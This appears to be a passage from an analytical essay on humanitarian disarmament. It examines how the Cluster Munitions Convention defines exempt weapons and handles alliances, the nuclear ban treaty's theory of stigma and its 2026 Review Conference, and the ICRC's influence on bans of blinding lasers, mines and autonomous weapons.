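King and colleagues had also warned that nobody could verify a limit on failure rates, so the treaty uses design features instead. It defines a cluster munition as a conventional munition designed to release explosive submunitions (the treaty's term for bomblets and larger devices) that each weigh less than 20 kilograms. Article 2(2)(c) excludes a weapon from this definition only if it has all five of the listed features designed to avoid "indiscriminate area effects" and the risks from duds.

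The weapon must contain fewer than ten submunitions, which limits both the area it can cover and the number of duds it can leave. At a failure rate of 10 per cent, a shell with nine submunitions would leave slightly less than one dud on average, while a shell with 49 M85s would leave about five.

To be exempt from the ban, a weapon's submunitions must each weigh more than four kilograms. Without this condition, a manufacturer could have put nine small grenades in a rocket and claimed it was not a cluster munition. Britain had a similar weapon, the CRV-7 helicopter rocket, which carried nine small bomblets. Dullum had suggested a minimum weight to close such loopholes. A heavier submunition also has more room for sensors and reliable fuzes, and a child is less likely to pick it up.

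The submunition must be designed to detect and engage a single target object, so it needs a sensor that can find, for example, a tank. This requirement addresses harm during an attack, because even a bomblet that exploded as intended would hurt people if it landed in a crowded street.

Each bomblet must have an electronic self-destruction mechanism, which blows it up if it finds no target or its main fuze fails. Most of the existing bomblets with self-destruct devices used a slow-burning fuse, which does not meet this requirement.

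Finally, the submunition must have an electronic self-deactivating feature, which makes it unable to fire once an essential part, such as the battery, has run down. This provides a backup if self-destruction fails, but the explosive is still there and clearance teams still have to remove it.

The French-Swedish BONUS shell passes this test, and the standard M85 shell fails every part of it.

| Condition | BONUS | M85 shell |
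|---|---|---|
| Fewer than ten submunitions | 2 | 49 |
| Each over 4 kg | About 6.5 kg | 0.292 kg |
| Detects and engages a single target | Yes, it scans the ground for vehicles | No, it explodes on impact |
| Electronic self-destruction | Yes | No, it uses a burning delay |
| Electronic self-deactivation | Yes | No |

BONUS is therefore not a cluster munition under the treaty. Military interests helped determine where the treaty drew the line. France and Norway wanted to keep such sensor-guided shells, and Borrie records that their officials discussed this privately before Dublin. France also wanted to protect a runway-attack missile called APACHE, which a weight limit could exempt. The exempted weapons were much less like those used in Lebanon than the M85 was, so the exceptions also had a humanitarian basis. But negotiators had learned from the M85 study to distrust manufacturers' claims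 about a weapon until it had been used in war, and sensor-guided shells had hardly been used in one.

It is also unclear whether the convention would ban a weapon that had all five features and still left many duds. The reference to avoiding indiscriminate effects could be an extra test, or it could merely explain why the five features are there. Canada's implementing act, as published by the Department of Justice Canada, lists the features but omits that reference, so under the act such a weapon would apparently remain legal however badly it performed.

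### Fighting beside allies: Article 21

Article 1 forbids members to "assist, encourage or induce" anyone to do what the treaty bans. This worried allies of the United States, which intended to keep its cluster munitions. A Dutch officer who refuelled an American bomber or passed on a target's position might be helping to use a banned weapon, and could face prosecution at home. In April 2008 Richard Kidd of the US State Department warned that "cooperation within NATO is in the crosshairs of the Oslo treaty". American diplomats lobbied many governments about this, and it became the hardest issue to settle in Dublin.

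The result was Article 21, which requires members to encourage other states to join and to make their best efforts to discourage them from using cluster munitions. It also lets members take part in military operations with non-members that might use them, "notwithstanding" Article 1. A member still may not use, make, stockpile or transfer the weapons itself, or expressly request their use when the choice of munition is exclusively its own.

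Campaigners generally read this narrowly: a member's soldiers may join an operation in which an ally uses cluster munitions, but may not knowingly help with that use. They argue that a broader reading would undo the ban on assistance and contradict the duty to discourage use. Governments that favour a broader reading can point to the word "notwithstanding", which would have little purpose if the ban on assistance applied in full. The rule on requests also counts against the narrow reading, because it seems to let a member request cluster munitions when it shares the choice of munition with an ally. Canada adopted a broad reading in its 2014 act. Earl Turcotte, who had led Canada's delegation in the negotiations, resigned from the foreign ministry in protest while the government was preparing the law.

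Article 21 does leave a gap in the ban, although it does not let members use cluster munitions themselves. It is harder to say whether the article was necessary. The landmine treaty has the same ban on assistance but no such article, and NATO members had operated alongside the United States under it for nine years. But American forces had hardly used antipersonnel mines in that time, while they had used cluster munitions in Yugoslavia, Afghanistan and Iraq. Members' treaty and alliance obligations were therefore much more likely to conflict over cluster munitions.

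### Britain's change of position

Britain had promised to give up older cluster munitions, which it called "dumb", but it arrived in Dublin hoping to keep both the M85 and the CRV-7. Its ministers had never fully agreed. Hilary Benn, the development minister, had questioned the policy in a letter to cabinet colleagues in November 2006 and had pressed the defence and foreign ministries to let Britain join the Oslo declaration.

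On 28 May 2008, with the talks almost over, Prime Minister Gordon Brown announced that Britain would support a ban on all its cluster munitions, including those still in service. Delegates agreed on the text that day and formally adopted it on 30 May.

Several things had weakened Britain's case for holding out. The M85 study had discredited the weapon Britain most wanted to keep. France, Britain's most important partner among the Like-minded, had reviewed its stockpile and concluded that most of it was of limited use. The chairman Ireland had chosen, Dáithí O'Ceallaigh, was a former ambassador in London with close contacts in the British government. And Article 21 let Britain join without giving up joint operations with the United States.

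The strict definition and the lenient rule on allies probably depended on each other. Borrie writes that the negotiators could not finish Article 1 until they had settled Article 21, and Britain would have found it much harder to accept a total ban on its own stocks if the treaty had also put its main alliance at risk. Unlike the landmine coalition, the cluster munitions coalition made a concession to America's allies, and 94 states, including Britain and France, signed the treaty in Oslo that December, according to Human Rights Watch's *Meeting the Challenge* (2010).

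## Banning a weapon whose owners stay outside: the nuclear ban treaty

The cluster munitions coalition persuaded Britain and France to give up weapons they owned, but the coalition that wrote the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons did not expect to persuade any owner. None of the nine states with nuclear weapons (Britain, China, France, India, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States) took part in the 2017 negotiations, and none has joined since. The treaty's supporters went ahead because they believed a ban could change how people regarded the weapons long before any government dismantled one.

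### Stigma before elimination

Most earlier plans for abolishing nuclear weapons relied on nuclear-armed states to negotiate a convention, destroy their warheads in stages and let inspectors check each stage. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), which members of an international doctors' movement launched in Australia in 2007, at first asked for such a convention. ICAN modeled itself on the landmine campaign, but its demand gave nuclear-armed states a veto because the process could not start without them. In the early 2010s, it switched to seeking a simpler treaty that states without nuclear weapons could write by themselves. This treaty would make the weapons illegal and leave most details of dismantling for later.

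The switch rests on a theory of how a ban could lead to disarmament. A treaty first makes nuclear weapons illegal for its members. The weapons then lose some of their status, and people come to see them less as the mark of a great power and more like poison gas. This puts pressure on allies that host the weapons or rely on them for protection, and on the firms that build and finance them. Finally, as the owners lose support and face more political pressure, they change their policies and negotiate elimination.

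At their first meeting, in Vienna in 2022, the treaty's members resolved to carry it out "with the aim of further stigmatizing and delegitimizing nuclear weapons", as ICAN reported. They also hoped to build a peremptory norm, a rule from which no state may exempt itself, such as the ban on slavery. The treaty cannot create one on its own, because it does not bind states that have not joined.

In *The Potential Stigmatizing Effect of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* (2018), Tom Sauer and Mathias Reveraert make the scholarly case that the treaty could stigmatize nuclear weapons. Some history supports them. In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), Nina Tannenwald argues that American leaders after 1945 came to regard using nuclear weapons as unacceptable, although no treaty banned it. But that taboo concerns use, and it developed while arsenals held tens of thousands of warheads. A government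 that believes nuclear weapons deter nuclear war can cite the horror of such a war as its reason for keeping them. For stigma to lead to disarmament, it has to extend from using the weapons to having them.

### From humanitarian conferences to a UN vote

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, five states may have nuclear weapons for the time being: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. The other members promised never to acquire them. In return, Article VI commits all members to pursue negotiations on disarmament. By 2010, many of the states without nuclear weapons thought the five had not honored this commitment.

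At their review conference that year, the NPT's members agreed on new wording that expressed "deep concern at the catastrophic humanitarian consequences" of nuclear weapons, as SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, records. The Red Cross had made a similar appeal a few weeks earlier. The wording gave sympathetic governments a reason to hold meetings about what the weapons do to people instead of how many each side should have.

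Norway held the first of these conferences in Oslo in March 2013, with 127 states. It concluded that no state or international body could deal adequately with the immediate emergency after a nuclear explosion. Mexico hosted 146 states in Nayarit in February 2014, and the chair's summary called for a legally binding instrument. The third conference, in Vienna that December, drew 158 states, including the United States and Britain for the first time. Human Rights Now, a Tokyo-based campaign group, credits the three conferences with leading to the treaty.

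The subject of the conferences also gave countries without warheads a claim to speak. These countries have little to offer in talks about the balance between arsenals, but they have an obvious interest in fallout, or in a famine caused by smoke from burning cities, because neither would stop at their borders.

At the end of the Vienna conference, Austria promised to work to "fill the legal gap for the prohibition and elimination of nuclear weapons". Treaties already banned biological and chemical weapons outright, but no global treaty banned nuclear ones. Austria invited others to join the promise, which became known as the Humanitarian Pledge, and 127 states eventually did. The pledge did not mention a ban treaty by name, so governments could support it before deciding what to negotiate. Campaigners could then ask each government how it intended to fill the gap.

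In 2016 a working group of the UN General Assembly, in which every state could take part and none had a veto, recommended negotiations on a ban. Austria, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, Nigeria and South Africa led the proposal in the Assembly. When a committee voted on it in October, North Korea voted in favour, China, India and Pakistan abstained, and the other five nuclear-armed states voted against. In December the full Assembly approved the proposal by 113 votes to 35, with 13 abstentions.

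The negotiators needed only a few weeks of meetings in New York, in March and then in June and July 2017. They adopted the text on 7 July by 122 votes to 1, with Singapore abstaining. The Netherlands voted against it, objecting that the text was incompatible with its NATO obligations. It was the only NATO member taking part, and had come largely because its parliament insisted. ICAN won the Nobel Peace Prize that autumn.

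The treaty entered into force on 22 January 2021, after fifty states had ratified it. Any fifty states were enough, so the nuclear-armed states could not delay it by not ratifying, as they have with the 1996 test ban.

### What members promise

Under Article 1, members may not develop, test, produce, acquire, possess, stockpile, transfer or receive nuclear weapons, or use or threaten to use them. They also may not let another state station its nuclear weapons on their territory, or "assist, encourage or induce" anyone to do what the treaty bans, wording the negotiators took from the earlier treaties.

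The ban on threats covers nuclear deterrence, which works by threatening retaliation. It also makes it hard for a treaty member to rely on an ally's nuclear weapons. A NATO government that helps plan nuclear missions, or asks the United States to keep its nuclear guarantee, would probably be encouraging another state to possess or threaten to use the weapons. The nuclear treaty has no exception for alliances like the one in Article 21 of the cluster munitions convention. Campaigners usually read the treaty as allowing a member to stay in NATO if it renounces the nuclear part of the alliance. The lack of an exception kept the ban consistent but made joining much harder for about thirty allies of the United States.

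Article 4 sets out how a state with nuclear weapons could join. The negotiators left its deadlines open, and the first meeting of members set them in 2022, according to the treaty page of the UN's disarmament office (UNODA).

| State's position | What Article 4 requires |
|---|---|
| It gave up its weapons after 7 July 2017 and before joining | Cooperate with an international authority that verifies the elimination |
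| It still has weapons when it joins | Take them off operational status at once, submit a plan within 60 days, and destroy them within ten years |
| It hosts another state's weapons | Have them removed within 90 days |

A state in any of these positions must report on its progress to each meeting of members until it has met its obligations. Current owners and hosts must also submit a declaration once they have done so. Members would still have to choose the authority that negotiates and verifies the elimination of weapons programmes, according to the treaty text in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026). Critics call this an obvious gap, since no government would dismantle its deterrent under an inspectorate that does not exist. The negotiators could reply that states without warheads had little to contribute to the design of warhead inspections,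 and that a state serious about joining would want to negotiate them anyway. Both points seem fair, but the treaty only outlines how nuclear weapons would be eliminated, in much less detail than it bans them.

Articles 6 and 7 deal with past harm. A member must provide medical care, rehabilitation and psychological support to people under its jurisdiction harmed by nuclear use or testing, and must take steps to clean up contaminated land. Other members must help those that are affected if they are able to. A member that has used or tested nuclear weapons also has a special responsibility to assist the members it harmed.

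That last duty has little effect, because the states that carried out nearly all the tests are outside the treaty. The Soviet Union tested in what is now Kazakhstan, and Britain and the United States tested in what is now Kiribati. Kazakhstan and Kiribati have joined, so they must now assist the victims of other countries' tests. The landmine treaty also puts the main duty to clear land on the affected state, but its members include rich states that used or exported mines, while the nuclear treaty's members have to find money for this work elsewhere.

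### The first Review Conference

The treaty's members held their first Review Conference in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026. The South African diplomat Xolisa Mabhongo presided. South Africa is the only country to have built its own nuclear weapons and then dismantled them, though it did so before the treaty existed. The treaty had 75 members and 26 other signatories, according to a UN News report carried by allAfrica, *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026). Another 46 states came as observers, but none of the nine nuclear-armed states attended.

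Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026) reported that the conference adopted a political declaration and nine decisions by consensus. Consensus was much easier here than in the CCW because the states with most reason to object were absent. The members promised to "challenge the dangerous fallacy of nuclear deterrence", according to a message from ICAN's director, Melissa Parke, in *Exciting conclusion to the Nuclear Ban Treaty review* (2026). They had made the case against deterrence at earlier meetings, arguing in their 2025 declaration that it "is posited on the very existence of nuclear risk", as quoted in Reaching Critical Will's *TPNW meeting of states parties sets out the next phase of work* (2025). A threat deters only if others believe it, so a government that relies on deterrence has to keep some real chance of nuclear war alive. Defenders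 of deterrence accept that risk but answer that a major war would be more likely without deterrence.

The members' main practical decision was to set up a voluntary, UN-managed mechanism to match communities harmed by nuclear tests with offers of help from governments and other organisations. They postponed a trust fund that would collect money in advance and distribute it, according to the Associated Press report in the Daily Sitka Sentinel, *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026). Perera (2026) writes in a detailed blog post, *TPNW First Review Conference 2026*, that a committee will continue to work on the fund and that members will next meet in late 2028.

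Members had been discussing such a fund since 2022. Survivors told them that the states responsible for the tests kept most of their medical studies classified, which sometimes prevented proper treatment. A United Nations (2025) report published before the third meeting records this complaint and the survivors' wish that the fund pay for medical and psychological care first. *Steps Towards a Voluntary Trust Fund for the TPNW* (Atwood and Delaflora Cassol, 2026) examines existing funds that could serve as models, including the Arms Trade Treaty's. So by December the members had a clear account of the need and several possible designs, but they had not agreed on the fund itself.

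The British think tank BASIC had warned of something like this in *Preparing for the First Review Conference* (2026), arguing that procedure would become the measure of success if members described progress mainly as more discussion. The matching scheme is more than procedure, because it can start work without waiting for the fund. But a community that attracts no donor will get nothing from it.

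### How far the chain has reached

The first link, legal prohibition, exists for the treaty's 75 members. Most of them had already promised under the NPT not to acquire nuclear weapons, and many belong to regional treaties that keep the weapons out of Latin America, Africa, the South Pacific, Southeast Asia or Central Asia. For these states, the main new duties are not to threaten to use nuclear weapons, not to help anyone do what the treaty bans, and to assist victims.

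Evidence that nuclear weapons have lost status is mixed. In *Japanese Public Opinion, Political Persuasion, and the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* (2020), Jonathon Baron, Rebecca Davis Gibbons and Stephen Herzog found that about three-quarters of their Japanese respondents wanted Japan to join the treaty. But in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans to imagine a war in which a nuclear strike on an Iranian city would kill two million civilians and save 20,000 American soldiers. Nearly 60 per cent said they would approve of the strike. If so many Americans would accept a nuclear strike on a city, the stigma on possessing nuclear weapons cannot be strong in the United States.

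Pressure on allies produced some early movement toward the treaty, which later reversed. The Arms Control Association's *States-Parties Meet on Nuclear Arms Ban Treaty* reports that several NATO members attended the 2022 meeting as observers, although Germany told the others it could not join the treaty. Germany and Norway did not return in 2025. Kuramitsu (2025) reported in *TPNW States Confront Escalating Nuclear Dangers* that Japan also stayed away that year despite pressure at home. Sweden voted for the treaty in 2017 but never signed it, and joined NATO in 2024.

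At the NPT review in spring 2026, Germany said it had to concentrate on strengthening deterrence and defence (statement reproduced by IALANA, an association of lawyers against nuclear weapons, 2026). Japanese politicians are debating whether to loosen a policy from the 1960s to let American nuclear weapons into the country. In *核兵器の禁止から廃絶へ* (2026), the Japanese campaigner Akira Kawasaki links this debate to a new American nuclear cruise missile.

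Popular support for the treaty may also be weaker than it looks. Michal Onderco and colleagues found in *When Do the Dutch Want to Join the Nuclear Ban Treaty?* (2021) that much of the Dutch support depended on NATO allies or nuclear-armed states joining too. This complicates the theory, which relies on some allies joining before the nuclear-armed states do.

The effect on firms is easier to see. Some banks and pension funds refuse to invest in companies that make nuclear weapons, but those companies have kept their government contracts.

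There is no evidence so far that the ban treaty has changed the policies of the states that possess nuclear weapons. No state has removed a warhead because of it. More than 12,000 warheads remain, and the total is likely to grow. The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons expired in February 2026 without a successor. Belarus has said since 2023 that it hosts Russian nuclear weapons, so the number of host countries has also risen.

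Supporters reply that five years is too short a test. Norms against slavery and chemical weapons took decades to spread, and the treaty's drafters never promised quick disarmament. That is reasonable, but a theory that sets no date can't be disproved by a lack of progress. A fairer test would be whether the intermediate steps are happening, for example whether an ally has joined the treaty or a host country has returned the weapons it holds. By the end of 2026, neither had happened.

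Some of the treaty's supporters are impatient too. In *Our Responsibility to Do More to Address the Disarmament Deficit* (2026), the Arms Control Association's statement to the Review Conference, Libby Flatoff credited the treaty with reinforcing norms against nuclear threats, use and testing, but told its members that it had "not put adequate pressure on the nuclear weapon states". She urged them to press Washington, Moscow and Beijing through their own diplomacy for specific steps, such as new talks and a freeze on the size of their forces. Her advice implies that stigma is unlikely to sway the nuclear-armed states unless diplomats put it to use.

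### Has the ban weakened the Non-Proliferation Treaty?

The NPT is the main legal barrier to the spread of nuclear weapons, so damage to it could outweigh whatever the ban achieves. Adam Mount and Richard Nephew raised this problem in *A Nuclear Weapons Ban Should First Do No Harm to the NPT* (2017), as the negotiations were starting. They worried that a government could leave the NPT, with its established inspections, and claim that the ban treaty was enough. They also worried that the ban would worsen the dispute between states with and without nuclear weapons until they could agree on nothing.

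The ban treaty partly addresses the first worry. Members must keep at least the inspection agreements they already have with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that civilian nuclear material does not go into weapons. The negotiators missed an opportunity by not requiring the agency's stricter inspections for members that had not accepted them, though the NPT does not require them either. No state has left the NPT for the ban treaty.

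The NPT's review conference failed to agree on a final document three times in a row for reasons largely unrelated to the ban, although the third failure, in May 2026, made the second worry seem more plausible. In 2015, two years before the ban existed, the United States blocked agreement over a proposed conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. In 2022 Russia objected to references to the Ukrainian nuclear plant it was occupying. In 2026 the United States insisted on a sentence about Iran that Iran would not accept, according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). IPS (2026) reported that the last draft made only a few references to the ban treaty.

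On this evidence, the charge that the ban has damaged the NPT looks weak. The ban could still have reduced goodwill in ways that these immediate causes do not show, but the resentment over Article VI came first and produced the ban, so the critics may have cause and effect reversed.

### Pressure that mainly democracies feel

Stigma works through journalists, voters, members of parliament and shareholders. Campaigners can lobby legislators in Berlin or picket a bank in Amsterdam, but they can do little of either in Moscow, Beijing or Pyongyang. Critics therefore fear that the treaty will weaken support for nuclear weapons in democracies and leave their rivals' arsenals untouched. If stigma worked only in the West, it might produce one-sided disarmament, which many Western supporters of this strategy would not want.

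ICAN's own examples tend to confirm that the pressure falls unevenly, since both come from democracies. Parke told reporters at the Review Conference that the meeting had already influenced nuclear powers. She pointed to Britain, which had opened an inquiry into the treatment of its nuclear test veterans the week before, and France, which had just widened compensation for victims of its tests. Veterans and survivors had campaigned on these issues for many years, so the timing alone is weak evidence that the conference prompted either measure. Neither measure affects the two countries' arsenals.

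Supporters answer that authoritarian governments also want to look respectable, particularly to the African, Asian and Latin American states that make up most of the treaty's membership. Their best example is from June 2022, when the treaty's members condemned all nuclear threats while Russia was making them over Ukraine. That November the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies that includes Russia and China, declared the use or threat of use of nuclear weapons "inadmissible". The treaty's members may have helped make that language normal, though India and China had their own reasons to want Russia to stop its threats. Russia's 2024 nuclear doctrine widened the circumstances in which it might use the weapons.

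## The Red Cross as a source of legitimacy

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) can take the case against a weapon directly to generals and military lawyers, including those campaigners cannot reach. Its support gives a treaty no legal force, but it makes a ban harder to dismiss as a pacifist demand. Campaigners value that support highly. Stop Killer Robots' *ICRC calls for new legal rules to address autonomy in weapons systems* claims that states have adopted no weapons treaty in recent decades without the ICRC's active involvement.

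### Its place in the laws of war

The ICRC is a private Swiss organisation, founded in Geneva in 1863 to help wounded soldiers. It is separate from the national Red Cross and Red Crescent societies, which work mostly in their own countries. The ICRC describes itself as neutral, impartial and independent, with a mandate that stems from the Geneva Conventions of 1949. Every state belongs to those treaties, which entitle ICRC delegates to visit prisoners of war and allow the organisation to offer help to all sides in a conflict. Governments have also given it the task of spreading knowledge of the laws of war and preparing their further development.

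Unlike campaign groups, the ICRC deals with armed forces as part of its ordinary work, for instance when it arranges prison visits or trains officers in the laws of war. Roughly every four years it meets governments and the national societies at an international conference, and it can put draft resolutions directly to states there. Because it takes no side in wars and does not oppose war as such, an army cannot easily assume that the ICRC's real aim is to disarm it.

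In its work on weapons, the ICRC draws on medical evidence from its war surgeons, its lawyers' reading of the rules, and its ability to bring military experts to private meetings. It used all three when it opposed blinding lasers.

### The ban on blinding lasers

Armies have long used lasers to measure distances and guide weapons. In the 1980s some began developing lasers that could attack optical sensors or human eyes. At the Red Cross conference of 1986, Sweden and Switzerland proposed a resolution calling the use of lasers against people illegal. Doswald-Beck, an ICRC lawyer who worked on the ban, recalls in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1996) that a few interested states objected and most of the others thought such weapons were science fiction.

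The ICRC began reading military journals, found signs that the weapons were real, and called four meetings of experts.

| Meeting | Who attended | What they examined |
|---|---|---|
| June 1989 | Military and laser specialists, eye doctors, psychologists, lawyers | Whether armies would build such weapons, whether they would blind, and whether the law already forbade them |
| May–June 1990 | Specialists in lasers and eye injuries | The technical and medical effects |
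| November 1990 | Doctors, surgeons and psychiatrists with experience of war injuries | How blindness compares with other battlefield injuries |
| April 1991 | 37 officials from 22 countries, and six of the scientists | Whether the use was lawful, and whether states should write a treaty |

The ICRC held the third meeting because opponents of a ban said that a blinded soldier was at least alive and no worse off than many others wounded in battle. The doctors' findings allowed the ICRC to respond that sudden blindness often led to severe depression and that medicine could not repair the damage.

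The legal argument went less well. The laws of war forbid weapons that cause "superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering", meaning more harm than needed to put a soldier out of action. The officials who met in 1991 disagreed about whether blinding lasers broke this rule, and Human Rights Watch reported that American military lawyers considered deliberate blinding legal. Many officials, Doswald-Beck writes, struggled to accept any limit on the harm an army could do to enemy soldiers, as opposed to civilians. But most participants wanted a specific treaty rule whatever the existing law said, so the ICRC could go ahead without winning the legal argument. The officials attended in a personal capacity, which probably helped because they did not have to defend a government position.

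The opportunity to ban blinding lasers came when the CCW's members agreed to hold a review conference, mainly to strengthen their rules on mines. Sweden insisted on leaving room for a new protocol. By January 1995, 25 countries had expressed support for a ban, and only the United States opposed one. Under the consensus rule, it could have blocked the ban alone.

The ICRC had meanwhile taken its case to the public. It published a brochure whose cover showed soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War, and the World Medical Association and veterans' groups joined its call. In spring 1995, the Chinese company Norinco advertised a portable laser that could "injure or dizzy" an enemy's eyes. The US Army was about to buy a rifle-mounted laser that could permanently blind people up to a kilometre away. Governments could no longer call the weapons science fiction. Human Rights Watch published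 details of the American programmes in May, and 51 members of Congress wrote to the Pentagon in July. On 1 September, three weeks before the conference, Defense Secretary William Perry announced that his department would prohibit lasers designed to blind permanently and would support negotiations.

The ICRC did not bring about this reversal alone. Its experts had finished their work four years earlier, but the Pentagon kept its policy until an American campaign group and members of Congress took up the issue, with the medical and technical case already prepared for them.

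The CCW's members adopted the protocol in Vienna on 13 October 1995. It bans the use and transfer of laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, even if blinding is only one of their combat functions. The ICRC's delegate helped add that last provision. The Americans had proposed the word "specifically", which the French took to mean "exclusively", so the delegate urged the conference to spell out the broader American meaning in the text.

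The ICRC had to give way on other points. It had proposed to ban blinding as a method of warfare, but Britain and the United States feared that soldiers who accidentally blinded someone with a rangefinder would face war crimes charges. For ordinary lasers, the protocol therefore requires only "all feasible precautions" against permanent blindness. It also does not cover incidental blinding by lasers used against optical equipment. Ten states wanted to ban production, but four objected that a ban would need verification. An eye specialist whom the ICRC brought to Vienna explained that the usual measure of eyesight suited cataracts better than laser injuries, but delegates kept it because some of them wanted a number. At a 2022 event organised by UNODA, however, the former American negotiator Michael Matheson said that the protocol's limited scope had helped to win over reluctant states.

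When the protocol entered into force in July 1998, the ICRC said in a press release archived by the Acronym Institute that this was the first time since the 1868 prohibition of exploding bullets that states had banned a weapon before armies deployed it on the battlefield. That is nearly right, though a note in Doswald-Beck's article mentions a dazzling laser that Britain had fitted to warships in the early 1980s. Peters (1996), in *Blinding Laser Weapons*, says more cautiously that the ban came before wide-scale deployment. It came just in time, since the US Army was ordered to stop its rifle laser programme on 5 October, while the conference was still sitting, and Norinco apparently withdrew its product.

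### The SIrUS project

The ICRC surgeon Robin Coupland wanted a medical test that would work for any weapon. This led to the SIrUS project, named after the legal phrase about superfluous injury and unnecessary suffering. *Towards a Determination of Which Weapons Cause "Superfluous Injury or Unnecessary Suffering"* (Coupland, 1998) draws on an ICRC database of 26,636 war-wounded people.

Coupland and a group of experts, most of them health professionals, used these records and military medical studies to describe what ordinary bullets and explosives had done over fifty years. No more than 22 per cent of casualties had died in the field. Of those who reached hospital, no more than 5 per cent had died there and fewer than 10 per cent had wounds in the most severe class. The experts also listed effects that such weapons did not commonly cause, including specific diseases, specific permanent disabilities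 and injuries with no proven treatment. A weapon designed to produce any of these effects, or to exceed the usual rates of death and severe wounds, would need special justification. The weapons that states had already banned or restricted all fell outside the normal range, which the project's supporters took as a sign that the test worked.

Doctors liked the idea, and the World Medical Association endorsed it in a resolution, WMA (1998). Governments did not adopt it. Their lawyers objected that the criteria measured only suffering, while the legal rule weighs suffering against military need. In 1999 the ICRC tried to meet this objection by asking states to weigh a weapon's effects against its military utility and to consider whether a less harmful weapon would do. But a government would still have had to defend a new weapon because of wound statistics, and these were incomplete. Hospital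 records miss people who die before arriving and rarely show exactly which weapon caused a wound or from what distance.

A deeper difficulty was that a baseline taken from familiar weapons makes any unfamiliar injury look excessive, even one that a soldier might prefer to a bullet in the stomach. The ICRC dropped the criteria in 2001, after a meeting with government experts, and the medical association rescinded its endorsement in 2008. Governments had been willing to hear medical evidence about lasers when they could still negotiate the rule themselves, but were less willing to accept a medical formula that might count against weapons they had not yet built.

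### From mines to nuclear weapons

The ICRC's opposition to landmines also began in its hospitals. Its surgeons found that injuries from buried mines needed on average twice as many operations as injuries from other weapons, and four times as much blood. In February 1994 its president, Cornelio Sommaruga, publicly called for a worldwide ban. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines had been asking for one for more than a year, but now the same demand came from an organisation that worked with the armies concerned. SIPRI records that the ICRC gave the CCW's review conference reports and working papers while it also ran an international media campaign for a ban. The ICRC also commissioned a study of how useful mines had been in past wars.

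The ICRC worded its demand on cluster munitions more cautiously than the campaigners did, but it now defends the full ban that states adopted. Its chief legal officer, Cordula Droege, defended it in a statement the ICRC published.

On 20 April 2010 the ICRC's president, Jakob Kellenberger, gave a speech on nuclear weapons to diplomats in Geneva. He reminded them that an ICRC doctor, Marcel Junod, had reached Hiroshima in September 1945 and seen what the bomb had done. Kellenberger argued that no organisation could provide adequate help after a nuclear attack, and that it was hard to see how any use of the weapons could comply with the laws of war. He did not declare every use illegal. In 1996 the International Court of Justice had been unable to decide whether a state could lawfully use nuclear weapons when its survival was at stake. Kellenberger asked governments to make sure, whatever their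 legal views, that nobody used the weapons again, and to negotiate a binding agreement to prohibit and eliminate them.

The NPT's members adopted their wording on "catastrophic humanitarian consequences" the following month. The speech contained little new information, since doctors had known about burns and radiation sickness for decades. It was politically useful because a government could now quote the Red Cross instead of the anti-nuclear movement. But the speech did not bring the nuclear-armed states into the later negotiations.

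### Its position on autonomous weapons

The ICRC began urging limits on autonomous weapons in 2015. On 12 May 2021 it recommended that states adopt new binding rules. These would prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and those designed or used to apply force against people. States would restrict all other autonomous weapons by limiting their targets, the area and duration of their use, and the situations in which armies may use them. They would also require human supervision and a way to intervene or switch the weapon off.

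The defence analyst Paul Scharre told Defense One (2021) that many states would probably be guided by this position, which he thought combined ideas from campaigners and the US government. A ban on unpredictable weapons builds on the existing rule against indiscriminate attacks. A ban on autonomous attacks on people is harder to derive from existing law, because soldiers are lawful targets. Peter Maurer, then the ICRC's president, based this recommendation on ethics as well as law in a speech published by the ICRC. Medical evidence from the ICRC's surgeons is of little help here, because a bomb from an autonomous drone causes the same wounds as one dropped by a pilot.

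In October 2023, ICRC president Mirjana Spoljaric and UN Secretary-General António Guterres jointly asked states to conclude a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026, according to UN News' *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems*. They renewed the appeal in August 2026, warning that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line".

The ICRC's main precedent for acting early is the laser protocol, which it cites in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026). The comparison is weaker than it was in 2021, since autonomous weapons are, according to the same paper, already in use and spreading fast. A ban on weapons that target people might still be preventive, since Al-Monitor (2026) reported in August that experts knew of no confirmed use of fully autonomous weapons directly against humans.

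After the CCW's members failed to agree on treaty negotiations that November, the ICRC (2026) said it regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Four days later, Spoljaric (2026) told the UN Security Council that no weapon should put fighting beyond human control.

### The limits of its authority

The ICRC depends on the trust of the armies it may want to criticise, and governments provide most of its money. It usually raises abuses in private with the government or armed group responsible, and speaks publicly only when that fails. In 1999 the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia ruled that a former ICRC employee could not testify about what he had learned in his work, because disclosure would endanger the organisation's access to prisoners. The ICRC can publish statistics about wounds, but its need for confidentiality means it will seldom give campaigners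 evidence against a particular army.

The ICRC's neutrality does not stop it from supporting a ban, but it can become harder to tell whether it is advising or campaigning. A photograph in Arete News shows an ICRC representative sitting beside ICAN's director of programmes at the closing press conference of the nuclear ban treaty's review in December 2026. Nuclear-armed governments might reasonably wonder whether the ICRC was still a neutral adviser on nuclear weapons.

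Governments that trust the ICRC to visit prisoners can still refuse its help in examining their own conduct, even on the laws of war, its own field. In 2015 the ICRC and Switzerland proposed annual meetings at which states would discuss how well they were obeying those laws. A group led by Russia resisted, and the plan failed, according to Digital Journal.

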